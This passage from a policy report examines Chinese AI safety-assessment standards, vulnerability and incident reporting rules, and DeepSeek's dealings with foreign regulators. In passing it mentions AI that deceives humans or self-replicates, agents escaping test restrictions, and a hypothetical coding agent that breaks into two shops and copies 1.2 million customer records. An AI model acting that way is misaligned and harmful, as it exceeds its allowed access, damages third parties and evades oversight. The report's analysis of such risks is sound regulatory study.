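- The software flags 96 in 1,000, so 90.4 per cent are acceptable. Pass.
- The model refuses 284 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 94.7 per cent. Fail.
- It refuses 12 of the 300 it should answer, or 4 per cent. Pass.

The chatbot fails this part of the assessment because the standard requires every result to meet its threshold. It made 284 refusals and needed 285.

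A result this close depends partly on luck. A model that refuses 95 per cent of such questions in the long run has about a 57 per cent chance of refusing at least 285 of 300 drawn at random. With a second draw, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 81 per cent. The standard doesn't limit how often a company may repeat its own test. Tests by officials guard against this if their questions differ from the company's.

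The 90 per cent threshold applies to the model's output before any filter has changed it. Testing unfiltered output is demanding, and it makes the tolerance of 100 unsafe answers in 1,000 easier to understand, since the public will use the chatbot with its filters on.

But an average can hide a complete failure on one subject. A company with 2,000 questions may devote only 20 to a given risk in the last three groups, so a model that answered all 20 badly would lose one percentage point. That may be acceptable for a risk like breach of business ethics. A test for help with biological weapons could not rely on an average, because a few useful answers to a malicious user might be enough to do great harm.

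The 2024 document also required at least three senior people to sign the report if a company did the assessment itself: its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legality. A company could report that it had met the requirements only in part, explain why and describe what it would do. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage and instead marks each item as compliant or non-compliant. Officials may still ask for signatures under their own filing rules.

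### What the tests measure

Foreign critics tend to see the system as censorship, with good reason, since the first group of listed risks begins with subversion of state power, harm to the national image and separatism. All the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed expected the officials' own tests to focus mainly on content control, although the CAC has never published their contents.

But the standard is broader than that. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400 concern the first group and 450 concern discrimination. Even the first group includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which many other governments also want chatbots to avoid. CSET wrote that some of the risks in the 2024 version, such as bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, are widely recognized internationally. A foreign regulator concerned with those subjects could learn from Chinese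 results if it could see them.

The 2024 document mentioned frontier risks. It told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this passage was in chapter 4, and the assessment had to cover only chapters 5 to 8. Companies had no threshold to meet or test to run for these risks. The 2025 standard omits the passage.

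Some of the 31 risks could still partly cover this. For example, an official might ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and count the answer as a danger to national security or health. The standard also has companies check their models for hidden backdoors and monitor user input for attacks, but these checks protect the model from attackers and do not measure how much the model could help them.

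The test method is also limited. A tester asks a question and judges the answer, which shows what the model will say. To find out what it can do, a tester could let it try to break into a computer network over several hours, or compare how far beginners get with a laboratory task with and without its help, but the standard calls for neither.

Other Chinese documents go further on paper. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, lists loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among its risks. The framework is guidance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening its monitoring and assessment of AI risks. This gives regulators a general mandate but does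 not require companies to test for any particular danger.

The two companion standards named in GB/T 45654-2025 also do not fill the gap. One covers the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data, and the other covers data labelling.

A general AI law could create firmer duties. China's planning agency said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to Merits & Tree. In November the news site ifeng reported that the agency also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. It will be unclear whether the law requires tests for frontier risks until the drafters publish a text.

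The existing system could plausibly take on the job. Officials already get access to a model before launch and can hold it back until the company changes it, which regulators in many countries cannot do. Bit Wise pointed out that a licensing system might one day be a powerful tool for governing frontier risks. The CAC would need different tests and people able to run them. It might also need to examine fewer models more closely. One lawyer said in 2024 that the agency was considering this because it struggled to keep up with the number of filings. The number of filed services has since risen more than sixfold.

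For now, a filing number is evidence that a service passed a review concerned mostly with content. Chinese officials keep their own tests secret, so they may have tested a model for dangerous capabilities, but a foreign government cannot infer that from the number.

### Models that need no filing

The filing duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as exempting research and internal applications. A company could therefore use its most powerful model internally to write code or conduct research without ever filing it.

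The filing requirement is less clear for products sold to businesses. The Measures count a company as a provider even if it offers its service only through a programming interface. People in the industry told Bit Wise that officials had sometimes required filings for products aimed only at businesses. The burden still appears lighter than for a public chatbot.

It is less clear whether developers of open-weight models have to file. These developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that others can download the model and run it on their own computers. Neither the Measures nor the 2025 standard mentions releasing weights. A developer that only uploads its weights does not obviously provide a service, so on a plain reading it does not have to file. The CAC might argue otherwise, because the definition of a provider includes those who offer services through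 "other means". A developer that also runs a chatbot for the Chinese public has to file that chatbot.

Whoever uses the weights to offer a public service in China must then file. The 2024 document also affected the developer indirectly, because it instructed companies building on another firm's foundation model to use one that had been filed. A developer that wanted Chinese businesses to adopt its model therefore had a good reason to file it. The 2025 standard drops that clause too, but only apps that use filed models can still take the easier registration route.

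Filing gives limited assurance about a model once its weights are public. The tests measure how the model behaves when the company submits it, but a user with the weights can later remove the company's filters or retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

None of these rules covers a service offered only to people abroad. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas while their filing in China is pending. Foreign users could then use a Chinese chatbot before the CAC has finished testing it.

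## Reporting software flaws and incidents

Chinese officials learn about an AI service through the filing systems around the time it launches. Two other sets of rules cover later problems. One covers flaws in software and hardware that an attacker could exploit, and the other covers incidents that have already done harm. Neither is specific to AI, but both apply to AI companies because they sell software and run networks.

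### The 2021 rules on flaws

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the provisions on security flaws in network products in July 2021. They took effect that September, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, treats them as current law. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) sets out what each group has to do.

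A company that makes a product must report flaws on MIIT's platform within two days, check and fix them, and warn users who need to take action. If it refuses to correct a violation, or the consequences are serious, the authorities can fine it 50,000 to 500,000 yuan.

People and organizations that look for flaws in other companies' products may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they assess the risk with the maker and leave the decision on publication to MIIT and the police ministry. They also may not give unpublished details of a flaw to anyone overseas except the product's maker. The fine for breaking these rules is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and officials can also suspend the violator's business or revoke its licence.

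Suppose a researcher in Shenzhen finds a flaw in a router made in Brazil. The researcher may tell the manufacturer, but not Brazil's cybersecurity agency or a Brazilian hospital that uses the router. If the manufacturer does business in China, it then has two days to tell MIIT. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, was fairly relaxed about the restriction, which he read as blocking the trade in "zero-days" (flaws for which no fix exists yet) but leaving researchers free to help foreign companies.

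Sources disagree on whether the researcher must also report to MIIT. Duan and Xie say the rules only encourage this. Chambers says the two-day deadline applies to anyone who operates a network, and Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in their Atlantic Council study *Sleight of hand*, say it applies to flaws in products that a company merely uses. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a maker that complies with the rules will report the flaw to MIIT once the researcher tells it.

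The rules clearly cover a bug in a chatbot's app, but it is less clear whether they cover a weakness in the model itself, such as one that lets a prompt bypass its safeguards.

### Log4j and Alibaba Cloud

The best-known test of the rules came within three months and involved Log4j, a free tool that records what a program is doing. Developers have built it into thousands of other software packages, and volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud computing business, found that an attacker who could get the right text into Log4j's records could run any code on the victim's machine. The flaw later received 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

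A US government panel reconstructed the events in Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022):

- **24 November:** Chen emails Apache a description of the flaw and code that demonstrates it.
- **9 December:** Chen warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, where a security company has posted a partly hidden screenshot of an attack.
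- **10 December:** Apache releases a fix earlier than planned, as attacks begin around the world.
- **13 December:** Alibaba reports the flaw to MIIT.

A third party had already told MIIT about the vulnerability on 9 December, according to a Reuters report cited in ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

On 22 December Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in sharing information on cyber threats. South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* said that membership of the scheme amounted to official recognition of a company's skill in spotting threats. The newspaper, which Alibaba owns, added that losing it could hurt the cloud business, though the damage was hard to estimate. MIIT made no public statement. According to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Says It Didn’t Know Severity of Bug* (2021),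 Alibaba Cloud replied that its engineer had followed industry practice in reporting the flaw to Apache and that the company had not at first realized how serious it was.

The rules allowed Chen to tell Apache, the product's maker, and did not require Alibaba to tell MIIT first. They therefore do not support accounts that present the suspension as punishment for telling foreigners first. Alibaba would have met the deadline if it had reported to MIIT by 26 November. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the two-day duty applied to Alibaba's own products, including those that contained Log4j, and that the report came 17 days late. The board could not officially confirm that MIIT had imposed the suspension, or confirm why.

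The board tried to find out by writing to the Chinese government, a small example of a foreign body questioning a company's home regulator. An official at the Chinese embassy in Washington read out a short statement on MIIT's behalf. The statement said that MIIT had issued public warnings about the flaw and gave the date of Alibaba's report, which was useful but which the board could not check. It did not mention the suspension, and the official refused to take further questions.

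The board worried that the case would discourage Chinese researchers from warning foreign developers. It also feared that the two-day rule could let the Chinese government exploit flaws before they were fixed. The Log4j episode is not an example of such exploitation, because MIIT received Alibaba's report only after the flaw was public. The board, which had access to classified information, also found no confirmed use of the flaw by Chinese or other hostile hackers before 9 December.

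### Do the reports reach the security services?

Cary and Del Rosso tried to trace where reports go after they reach MIIT by reading Chinese regulations, the charters and annual reports of vulnerability databases, and lists of member companies. The 2021 rules require MIIT to share reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT runs its own database and gives its technical partners access to reports. These partners include a military contractor that has been linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem, and the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

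This is good evidence that a route exists, since much of it comes from Chinese institutions' own documents. But it does not show that any particular flaw was passed on this way or that hackers then used it. Cary and Del Rosso infer that organizations with offensive missions use such material because they have access to it, arguing that they would be negligent to ignore it. The two researchers could not see inside MIIT's platform, which admits only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number.

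Other evidence concerns what happened to the flaws:

- In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and concluded that the Ministry of State Security was probably holding back serious flaws from its own public database while its hackers used them. This is the most direct evidence of misuse, but it predates the 2021 rules and concerns a different, voluntary database.
- In 2022 Microsoft found that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso caution that it had less than a year of data.
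- CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that MIIT was not passing reports to manufacturers. One foreign manufacturer told them that it sent MIIT its own flaws and received none in return. The fall could also have other causes, such as researchers reporting less.

*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits software flaws submitted to the Chinese government. The evidence supports this fairly well for the ministry's own database, but it is circumstantial for the reports that companies make to MIIT under the 2021 rules.

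The security services also have other sources. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from membership requirements that 151 companies must supply the Ministry of State Security's database with at least 1,955 flaws a year, including at least 141 critical ones. The actual numbers are unknown. Leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, suggest that hacking contests are another source. According to Insurance Journal (2025), employees discussed asking the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese contest. The 2021 rules mainly give the state access to flaws that companies find in their own products, which it previously had no general way to collect.

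Chinese officials have said little in reply. When Cary and Del Rosso sent CNCERT questions, it referred them to the press releases on its website. In the statement it read to the American board, the Chinese embassy called cybersecurity a common challenge for all countries but did not address the concern about hacking.

The system may also help defenders. Cary and Del Rosso accept that Chinese security companies could learn to detect attacks before a fix is ready if they see reports early. But any central store of unfixed flaws is a target for thieves. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, the security entrepreneur Katie Moussouris said the biggest problem would be if other countries copied the requirement.

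The uncertainty gives foreign AI companies a reason to be careful about what they tell a Chinese regulator. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards could be valuable to an attacker, though a summary of safety results is of little use.

### Incident reports since November 2025

Companies report cybersecurity incidents under separate CAC measures, in force since 1 November 2025. These add deadlines and procedures to an older duty to report, which Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces to China's main laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

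China's cybersecurity incident reporting rules apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, including foreign companies. The four grades of incident are ordinary, relatively large, major and particularly major, and all but ordinary incidents must be reported. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives an incident affecting the personal information of more than a million people as an example of one that must be reported.

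The deadlines depend on who runs the affected system, as the CAC explained in its official answers to reporters.

| Who runs the system | First report | Onward report if the incident is major or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power or telecoms networks | To the authority that protects the sector and to the police, within 1 hour | To the central CAC and the police ministry, within half an hour |
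| Central Party and government bodies | To the body's own cyberspace office, within 2 hours | To the central CAC, within 1 hour |
| Everyone else | To the provincial CAC office, within 4 hours | To the central CAC, within 1 hour, and to other relevant provincial departments |

Operators must also follow any rules for their own industry and tell the police if they suspect a crime. They can report incidents by calling the 12387 hotline or using a website on CNCERT's domain.

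According to China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an operator short of time need only identify itself and the system in its first report, and describe what happened, the impact and its response so far. Within 24 hours it must add the likely cause, the expected further harm, and leads for investigators, such as possible attackers and the flaw they used. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it sends a full analysis of the causes, the damage and who was responsible.

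An operator that reports late, lies or conceals an incident faces heavier penalties if this leads to serious harm. One that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may escape punishment. This gives companies a reason to be candid, but officials may still struggle to discover an unreported incident. MIIT could tell that Alibaba had reported late because the flaw had become public.

### When an AI agent breaks into another system

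The measures do not mention AI. They define an incident by its harm to networks, systems or data and its negative effects on the country, society or economy. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) lists cyberattacks and software defects among the causes. If an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, broke into a Chinese company's system and did enough damage, that would therefore be a reportable incident. This should be true even if no human ordered the attack.

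But the definition leaves out some events that worry AI safety researchers. If an agent tries to break into a system and fails, or escapes its restrictions during a test without damaging anything, the event doesn't count because no harm has occurred. A break-in abroad may not count either if it has too little effect on China's own society or economy, though this is the case a foreign government would most want to hear about.

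Suppose an AI company in Shanghai finds at 9 a.m. on Monday that its coding agent has broken into two online shops, one in China and one in Brazil. The agent used an unpublished flaw in database software from a Brazilian manufacturer that also sells in China. It copied the records of 1.2 million customers of the Chinese shop. The AI company immediately calls the Chinese shop and the manufacturer. The table shows the deadline for each step, assuming the Chinese shop is not critical infrastructure.

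| Latest time | What happens | Who in China learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The AI company calls the Chinese shop and the manufacturer | The AI company and the shop |
| Monday, 1 p.m. | The shop makes its first report | The provincial CAC office, and the police if the shop suspects a crime |
| Monday, 2 p.m. | The province reports upward, but only if the incident is major or worse | The central CAC and other provincial departments |
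| Tuesday, 1 p.m. | The shop adds the cause and leads, if the 24 hours run from its first report | The provincial CAC office |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The manufacturer reports the flaw | MIIT, which later tells the police ministry and CNCERT |
| 30 days after the incident is resolved | The shop sends its full analysis | The provincial CAC office |

The incident involves 1.2 million records, which makes it at least "relatively large". If it is rated no higher, the measures set no deadline for telling the central CAC, although its staff might hear of it sooner through the national hotline.

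The first step is the weakest. The shop clearly has to report, but the AI company may not have to, because the agent damaged someone else's system. If the company didn't report, officials could know about the theft by Monday afternoon without knowing that an AI agent was responsible. If the agent had entered only the Brazilian shop, perhaps nobody would have to file an incident report in China.

The Brazilian government appears nowhere in the table. None of the measures' 14 articles provides for telling a foreign state. It could still learn of the incident in several ways, with different conditions:

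- **From the manufacturer.** The AI company needs no permission to tell the manufacturer about the flaw. The manufacturer could then warn the Brazilian authorities, since the ban on sharing applies to those who look for flaws in other people's products. This is probably the fastest lawful route, but it carries news of the flaw and not necessarily of the agent.
- **From the AI company.** The company could not safely give the Brazilian government details of the flaw before publication. The rules offer no permit for this, only the option of asking MIIT and the police ministry to allow early publication. Neither set of rules forbids the company to say simply that its agent broke into a Brazilian shop, though a cautious company would consult officials first in case secrecy laws apply.
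- **In response to a police request.** If Brazilian police asked for the agent's activity logs, stored in Shanghai, the company would need approval from the Chinese authorities under Article 36 of the Data Security Law.
- **From the Chinese government.** The CAC could decide to warn Brazil, but the measures do not oblige it to, and a bilateral warning line would need its own agreement.

CNCERT might offer a more routine channel. According to a Chinese government paper cited by Cary and Del Rosso, it has incident-response arrangements with teams in 31 countries. China has not published the list of countries or the terms of the arrangements, so outsiders cannot tell whether Brazil is included or whether CNCERT would have to warn Brazil about an attack that began in Shanghai.

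## DeepSeek and the foreign regulators

Several Chinese laws apply when a foreign authority questions a Chinese AI company. The broadest is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which would stop the Shanghai company from giving Brazilian police its agent's logs without approval. The article applies even if the company volunteers the data. The Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021) points out that an earlier draft covered only data that a foreign authority had requested, but the final text dropped that condition. The firm thinks the article covers even some financial filings to the American securities regulator.

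### What each law forbids

| Law | What it forbids without approval | Who can approve | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 36 | Giving data stored in mainland China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body | "Competent authorities", not named | A warning and up to 1 million yuan; up to 5 million and possible loss of the business licence if the consequences are serious |
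| Personal Information Protection Law (2021), Article 41 | The same, for personal information | "Competent authorities", not named | In serious cases, up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover |
| Law on International Criminal Judicial Assistance (2018), Article 4 | Giving a foreign country evidence or help in a criminal case | The Chinese authorities responsible for the type of case | None in the law itself |
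| State Secrets Law (revised 2024), Article 28 | Sending material that contains state secrets abroad | The relevant government department | Prison under the Criminal Law, up to life |
| State Council regulation on foreign jurisdiction (April 2026) | Carrying out, or helping with, a foreign measure that the Ministry of Justice has declared improper | The Ministry of Justice, with other ministries | An order to stop; then fines and limits on trade, data transfers and travel |

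A company that wants permission under Article 36 must first work out whom to ask. Soon after the Data Security Law passed, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the law does not identify the competent authority. The text of Article 41 in Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information* does not identify it either.

The 2018 law is narrower because it covers only criminal cases. An ordinary inquiry by a privacy regulator falls outside it, though a prosecution that followed might not. The secrets law is hard to apply because officials decide what counts as a secret, and a company may not know what they would classify as one.

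Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes the April 2026 regulation, the newest of the five, as targeting foreign measures that break international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and companies. The Ministry of Justice decides which measures qualify. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, it must also consider whether the foreign state has an "appropriate connection" with the conduct that state is trying to regulate. Once the ministry announces its finding, nobody may carry out the measure or assist with it. A Chinese company that has no choice but to comply with the measure can apply for an exemption.

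Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, explain that penalties come in stages. Officials first call the company in and tell it to correct its conduct. The ministry can then issue the company an order, and the fines and trading limits follow if it disobeys. A Chinese company that suffers harm can also sue whoever helped the foreign state. Any rules in the laws on data security or judicial assistance take priority, so Article 36 still applies in full.

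The Ministry of Commerce has had its own blocking rules since 2021 and issued its first order under them in May 2026. The rules mainly concern foreign sanctions that stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries, so they matter less for requests for information.

### The first orders against the EU

The Ministry of Justice has used the new regulation against European Union (EU) investigators. In April 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission suspected Nuctech of benefiting from unfair subsidies, and its inspectors asked for staff emails, which the company kept on servers in China.

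Nuctech objected that handing them over would break Chinese law, citing Article 36, Article 41 and the secrets law, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission’s Extensive “Dawn Raid” Powers* (2024) notes that a company may in principle object that it risks criminal penalties abroad, but Nuctech did not persuade the judges. An EU court refused in August 2024 to suspend the demand, and a higher court agreed in March 2025. The main reason, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, was that Nuctech had not shown that complying would cause it serious and irreparable harm. These interim rulings did not settle whether the demand was lawful.

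At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech told the court that it had handed over digital information "under duress", at the risk of breaking the Data Security Law (MLex's *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*). The Commission had therefore obtained the data despite Article 36. On 15 May, China's Ministry of Justice declared the EU's cross-border inquiries in the case improper and barred any organization or individual from assisting them. It objected in particular to demands for "broad and unnecessary information located within China" (translated in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*, 2026).

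The ministry made a second announcement on 19 August about the Commission's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy (Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026)). A spokesperson made nearly the same complaint, accusing the EU of arbitrarily demanding extensive information located in China (Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026)).

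A company can now show a European court that its own government has forbidden it to answer. Geopolitechs doubts that this will help much, because the Commission often draws unfavourable conclusions from missing data. In a 2010-2011 case about coated paper, Chinese banks withheld loan records, citing confidentiality. The Commission replaced their figures with higher interest rates from elsewhere, which made the loans look like large subsidies. The paper companies challenged this in court and lost.

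### What companies remain free to publish

None of these laws stops a company from publishing ordinary research. Foreign authorities, like anyone else, can get a paper or model weights from a public website without the company handing anything over to them.

State secrets are an obvious exception, and export controls may be another. In *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article for the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, Zhang (2026) warns that a developer seeking to enter the EU market could trigger Chinese restrictions on sending the weights of frontier models abroad. Those restrictions have not stopped Chinese model weights from reaching foreign users. Zhang also reports that companies from Silicon Valley to Europe increasingly use Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

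### Italy: an answer in one day

On 28 January 2025, as its chatbot was drawing worldwide attention, DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, received questions from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. The Garante asked what personal data the company collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data on servers in China (Li 2025, *Italy Regulator Requests DeepSeek for Personal Data Information*). It also asked about the data used to train the system and, if DeepSeek had collected people's data from the web, whether it had properly informed them (datenschutz notizen, *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*).

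DeepSeek replied the next day. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to it. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed, describes how officials checked these statements. They found that the app was gone, but that the website still worked in Italy and people with accounts could still log in. Because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, the Garante rejected the company's main argument.

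On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It found that the company had failed to cooperate, had no representative in the EU, and had a privacy policy that was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. It also objected to the storage of Italians' data in China. The Garante had asked where the data was stored, and it took the answer from DeepSeek's public privacy policy.

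The Garante called the reply entirely insufficient in a press release the same day, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025), and said it had opened a fuller investigation. The restriction has no end date, and the order defers any further decision until that investigation is over.

### South Korea: eleven weeks and a list of changes

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced its own investigation of DeepSeek on 7 February 2025. Its investigators found the app silently contacting servers belonging to ByteDance, Douyin's owner, according to *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New downloads stopped in mid-February. IAPP says that DeepSeek withdrew the app voluntarily, while The Express Tribune (2025) says that the regulator halted the downloads. DeepSeek acknowledged that it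 had paid too little attention to the country's privacy rules, and it did not dispute that Korean law applied to it.

On 24 April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to four companies in China and the United States without proper consent (Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025)). One of them, a ByteDance business in Beijing called Volcano Engine, received details of users' devices and the text they had typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek told the commission that it did this to improve the user experience, and that it had blocked the transfer of users' prompts from 10 April. Nam Seok, a commission official, said that ChatGPT also transfers data abroad, and that the difference was that DeepSeek had not informed users or got their permission.

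The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine, improve its security and appoint a representative in South Korea. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that if the company accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an official order, and it would have to report its progress within 60 days. The app returned to South Korean app stores before the end of April. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025 and lists "corrective implementation" among its results.

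| | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening to main decision | 2 days | About 11 weeks |
| DeepSeek's position | EU law does not apply to us | We overlooked some local rules |
| What the regulator checked for itself | App stores, website and privacy policy | Where the app sent its data |
| What it learned | Little beyond what was public | Which companies received data, and that prompts were included |
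| Consequence | A restriction with no end date | Changes to the service, then the app's return |

### Why the outcomes differed

Chinese law explains little of this. Article 36 had been in force since September 2021 and applied equally to both regulators. DeepSeek could have told the Garante that it needed Beijing's permission to answer, but its reply, as described in the Italian order, relied only on European law. In South Korea, the company answered a foreign authority that had the power to penalize it and explained its data transfers. It may have had approval, or Chinese officials may not have minded, but outsiders cannot tell which.

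Market interest is a better explanation. DeepSeek told Italy that it had no plans to enter the market, but it wanted to restore its app in South Korea. It may also have had more at stake in Italy, because accepting that the GDPR applied to it there would have meant conceding the point to every other European privacy regulator. That is an inference from DeepSeek's legal position, not something the company has said.

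The regulators also behaved differently. The Garante gave up on DeepSeek two days after its first letter, in a week when the company was overwhelmed by new users and, by its own account, cyberattacks. Korea's PIPC let it suspend downloads, fix the problems and come back. In 2024 the PIPC had fined AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site that also sent data to China, 1.97 billion won and made it rewrite its privacy policy. DeepSeek therefore had reason to expect that ignoring the commission would lead to a penalty and that complying would settle the matter.

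Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but they show that a Chinese AI company can answer a foreign regulator in some detail when it wants to, at least about how it handles users' data. In South Korea, the strongest evidence still came from the regulator's own technical work. Neither inquiry was about whether the model was dangerous.

### What the EU can demand about a model

The EU's AI Act goes further than privacy law because it entitles a foreign authority to information about the model itself. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, wherever those providers are based. According to the European Commission, they must write technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it for dangers,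 reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A developer that releases its model under a free and open licence need not supply the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Zhang puts the threshold for systemic risk at 70 billion parameters (in effect, the model's weights). The Act instead presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, so a large model trained with relatively little computing power could fall below that threshold.

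The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out its powers by article:

- demand documents and information (Article 91);
- evaluate a model and obtain access to it if necessary (Article 92);
- order the provider to take corrective measures (Article 93);
- impose fines (Article 101).

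The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked these developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

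The EU commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the companies that received the information requests. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* says only that they were spread across the world, so it is unclear whether any were Chinese. The companies whose safety incidents have led to public questions are American. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning both in late November.

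The AI Office is watching at least one Chinese company, DeepSeek. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* quotes an internal document that lists concerns about government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. Nobody has reported that the Office has formally demanded answers from DeepSeek.

Chinese model developers have stayed out of the EU's voluntary arrangements. About 190 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a code on marking AI-generated content that took effect alongside the August rules. Zhang found no Chinese model developer among the signatories and names only one Chinese company, the computer maker Lenovo. Signing would have given developers a simpler way to prove that they comply. Those that don't sign can expect officials to examine them case by case.

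Western companies have also been slow to comply with the binding rules. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 training summaries in early August and judged another 20 overdue (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had assessed earlier summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, describes the main problems as vague or incomplete information and summaries that are hard to find. A missing summary from a Chinese company is therefore weak evidence that Chinese law prevented the company from publishing one.

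### A request for training documents

Suppose the AI Office writes to an imaginary developer in Hangzhou to request the technical documentation for its open-weight model, which poses systemic risk. The company keeps that documentation on servers in Hangzhou.

The company's lawyers would first ask whether the AI Office is a "law enforcement body" under Article 36. The law doesn't define the term, but in Chinese usage law enforcement includes the work of administrative agencies as well as the police, and the AI Office can investigate and fine. Global Law Office's view that the article covers filings to a securities regulator also supports a broad reading. A cautious lawyer would assume that Article 36 applies.

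It is also unclear what counts as "data stored in China". The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form. Read literally, that covers a reply that the company drafts and saves on an office computer, and it would have covered DeepSeek's written answers to Italy and South Korea. Chinese officials may well read the article more narrowly in practice, but relying on that would be risky for the company.

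Different parts of the file raise different problems.

| What the AI Office asks for | Chinese rules that could apply | How clear the position is |
|---|---|---|
| Design and size of the model | Article 36 | Fairly clear if already published: the company can point to its paper |
| Sources of training data and how the company selected them | Article 36; rules on exporting "important data" if the sources include any | Unclear, especially for data from state bodies |
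| Samples of the training data | The same, plus Article 41 if they contain personal information | The company needs approval if Article 41 covers the AI Office |
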